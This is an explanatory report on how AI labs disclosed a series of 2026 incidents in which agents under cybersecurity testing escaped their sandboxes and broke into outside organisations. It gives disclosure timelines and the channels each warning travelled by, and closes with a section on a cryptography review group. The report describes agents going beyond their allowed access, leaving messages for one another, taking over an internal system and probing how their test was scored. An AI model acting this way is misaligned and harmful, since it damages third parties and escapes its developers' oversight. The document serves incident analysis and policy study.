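In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computers of outside organisations, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking skills. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether the labs warn each other of danger. All four companies had signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement and, by OpenAI's account, three of them were talking privately about safety from July. None of the four has said that its first warning came through either channel. Anthropic searched for its own failures after OpenAI published an account of one, and the other three labs heard about a faulty test from the company that had run it.

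### How long each disclosure took

The most serious attack hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published a notice on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence that the company's own agents were involved. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

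The table gives the known dates for this attack and six other incidents. Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme for older people. Irregular is a testing company that worked for all four labs.

| Incident | Discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Notice to other labs | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents gain access to a Medicare portal, 18 June | Not known | 10 September | 10 September | Not known | Late September |
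| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | Police by 16 July; European Commission before OpenAI's post | None known before OpenAI's post | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | 23–24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July) | European Commission before publication | Not known; Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July |
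| OpenAI model breaches a website in an Irregular test | OpenAI learned on 29 July | By 4 August | Not known | Not known | 4 August |
| Models from OpenAI and another lab exceed their limits in a British government test, from 25 July | 28 July | Not known | A government body ran the test | The testers told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August |
| Meta model breaches a company in an Irregular test | Meta learned in late July | Date not known | Not known | Not known | 5 August |
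| Google model breaches three companies in an Irregular test, May | Google learned in late July | Date not known | Date not known | Not known | 18 September |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta usually published within about a week of learning of a breach, but discovering breaches took much longer. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April and went unnoticed for about three months, but the company published six days after finding all three of its cases. The 84 days in the Medicare case run from the access to the notice, so they include any delay in noticing or reporting the problem.

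A public warning doesn't always change what other people do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, began its British test four days after OpenAI's post about Hugging Face. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, but CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes it admitting that the models went further than it had expected. The institute counted 19 unauthorised events, two involving an OpenAI model, according to a 4 August post by OpenAI (2026). It contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, but took six days to tell OpenAI.

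### One faulty test at four labs

Irregular is based in Tel Aviv and has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*. It gives a model a fictional target to hack, so that a lab can judge how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands. The labs' models were not supposed to have internet access in these tests, but a mistake in the setup gave them access, and some attacked real organisations.

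*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that all three of Anthropic's cases involved Irregular. The cases at Meta and Google and one of OpenAI's also involved Irregular. The Hugging Face attack was separate, because it happened in OpenAI's own test environment. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed in September that the breaches in its tests at all four labs were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

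Anthropic, however, says that it alerted Irregular. OpenAI's public post of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It started on 23 July, found signs of trouble the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. It told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular privately warned OpenAI about another of OpenAI's own failures. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian report that relays CNBC.

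None of this arrived in time to prevent the same failure elsewhere. Anthropic's first case was in April and Google's was in May, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until late July, so better communication between the labs could not have helped.

The breaches were easy to miss because they were rare, occurring in six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing one. But once Anthropic had a reason to search all of them, it found the first signs within a day. Anthropic might have searched sooner if any lab had warned that test agents were reaching the internet, even in an unrelated test.

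Sharing a supplier spread one mistake to four competitors, but it also meant that the supplier, Irregular, knew whom to warn. Irregular was less useful to the public because it had clients to protect. On 7 August, it declined to say whether any other client had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case remained secret for another six weeks.

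In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its August account, Irregular said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly. That is hard to reconcile with Google's silence at the time. Irregular also called for clearer ways for organisations to share information after an incident, with rules agreed in advance for sensitive evidence such as transcripts.

Google decided its case did not need public disclosure, arguing that the model had caused no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real system, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reports that Google compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which friendly hackers find flaws for a reward. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, replied that the models were still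 carrying out real cyberattacks.

Google's silence probably did the other labs little harm, because Irregular had already warned the affected ones and fixed the fault. It did more harm to outsiders trying to judge how common such failures were. For seven weeks, they had reason to think that Irregular's mistake had affected three labs, when it had affected four.

### What OpenAI missed, and what outside reviewers added

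OpenAI had warnings of its own in the six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down, reported a software fault to the program's maker on 6 July, and resumed its hacking tests the next day. The attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July.

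Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the observations in May as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The public post that prompted Anthropic's review came eight weeks after the observations. It is not known whether OpenAI privately told any other lab about them.

It is also not public whether any other lab that used the same software heard about the fault when the software's maker did. The Forum's agreement might not have covered the fault, since it was in an ordinary program.

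OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review the agents' behaviour, and they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI (2026) had initially described them as looking for the answers. The difference matters to other labs because they can protect answers by storing them elsewhere, but this may not stop agents that are trying to understand the scoring.

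But the review was seriously limited, because OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period begins after the warnings in May and June and ends before OpenAI discovered its agents' role. The reviewers could therefore explain what the agents did during the attack, but the public has only OpenAI's own account of why its staff had let the tests continue and how they handled the disclosure.

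Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts from Anthropic's three incidents. A month later, Anthropic was still planning the review.

### Which incidents the labs had to report

European rules probably applied to some of these cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the EU code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. OpenAI told the European Commission within about a day of its discovery, and Anthropic did so within six days of its own. Both reported before they published, and both met the 15-day deadline. Whether Anthropic met a shorter deadline depends on the exact date of its notice and how the code classifies the breaches.

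These deadlines may not apply, because it is disputed whether the AI Act covers models in testing. Google's case is even harder to judge. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says a spokesperson told reporters that the company had notified authorities, but it does not give a date or name the authorities.

California's Senate Bill 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a developer would usually have no duty to report an agent that breaks into a company's database without hurting anyone. One part of the definition might fit the Hugging Face attack better, because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. But the deception must also show a materially greater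 risk of catastrophe, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. It is not publicly known whether any of the labs filed a report.

In a letter dated 7 August about Meta's incident, US senators concluded that federal law was inadequate and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). OpenAI introduced its own incident-reporting framework on 16 September and disclosed six more cases of models misbehaving. The framework and disclosures are useful, but a company that writes its own reporting rules can decide what to leave out.

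A reporting deadline that starts when a lab discovers a breach would have shortened Google's seven weeks of silence if it had required public notice. It would not have shortened the months in which nobody noticed the breaches in Irregular's tests. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require labs and their contractors to monitor tests as they run or search the records soon afterwards.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

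Anthropic researchers found a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, a way of protecting data that experts hope will resist future quantum computers. Before publishing the finding on 30 November, the company shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The attack posed no practical danger. Reviewers told NPR that it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

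Word of the finding spread even though the drafts were kept private. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that some researchers heard about it after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, and that *Nature* speculated about a cryptographic breakthrough on 26 November. Online rumours then exaggerated the finding into a fast way to break the RSA encryption used across the internet, but Anthropic's result did not affect RSA.

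An Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group on 29 November, after Anthropic had circulated its drafts and a day before it published. He later clarified that the group was independent of Anthropic. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) counts 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT. They serve in a personal capacity. Their task is to review advances in breaking encryption and to advise on how to disclose a break, tell the people affected and prepare replacements.

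The group published its first assessment on the same day as Anthropic's paper. The group found no practical break of the encryption standards in use. Anthropic's attack would take more computation than the attacks already known against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the current standards designed to resist quantum computers. The group advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant standards, to combine methods based on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them quickly replace a method that fails.

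The members could probably respond so quickly because many of them had attended the MIT workshop. Checking such work from scratch takes longer. Claude took about a week to develop an improved attack on a weakened version of another encryption method, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

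Hugging Face had no equivalent group to turn to in July. METR and Redwood had to wait for the lab concerned to invite them, and they published their findings 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. A standing panel that already knew the labs' test environments might have been able to tell the other labs within days what to look for. But agent incidents would be harder to review than a mathematical paper, because the evidence is in private logs that may contain stolen passwords and customers' data.

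The cryptographers' group's website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026). The group can give early advice only if a lab shows its members the work. Nine days before the launch, one member, Chris Peikert, argued that labs should give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and publish attacks that fail. If outsiders knew what AI had failed to break, rumours like those in November would be easier to dismiss.

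### Which channel carried each warning

| Warning | Who received it | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can escape a test and attack outsiders | Anthropic | OpenAI's public post |
| Irregular's test is connected to the internet | Irregular | Private notice from Anthropic |
| The same fault affected other clients | OpenAI, Meta and Google | Private notices from Irregular |
| Models exceeded their limits in the British test | OpenAI | Private notice from a government tester |
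| OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside organisations | European Commission | Notices to the regulator, possibly under a legal duty |
| An agent had accessed a Medicare portal | US government | Notice 84 days after the access |
| Meta's and Google's models had breached companies | The public | The press, followed by company confirmation |
| A theoretical weakness in lattice-based encryption | Cryptographers and the US government | Private drafts, then publication |

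The Frontier Model Forum does not appear in the table because no public account mentions it passing on any of these warnings. It may have helped afterwards, for example by sharing technical details once the labs knew what had happened. But each of the four labs is known to have received its first warning about Irregular's tests, or its reason to look for a problem, from somewhere else.

The labs' private talks are even harder to assess, because the people involved could easily have discussed the attacks in private. Still, Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's post, that AI executives were publicly demanding more details of how the attack had happened. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Unless OpenAI told them privately, the other labs had to wait until late August for most of the details.

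The press mattered most when a company had not chosen to disclose an incident. Mann's article in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, revealed Meta's case before Meta confirmed it, and the Wall Street Journal did the same with Google's. Meta had known about its case for only about a week and might have published anyway, but Google had already decided not to.
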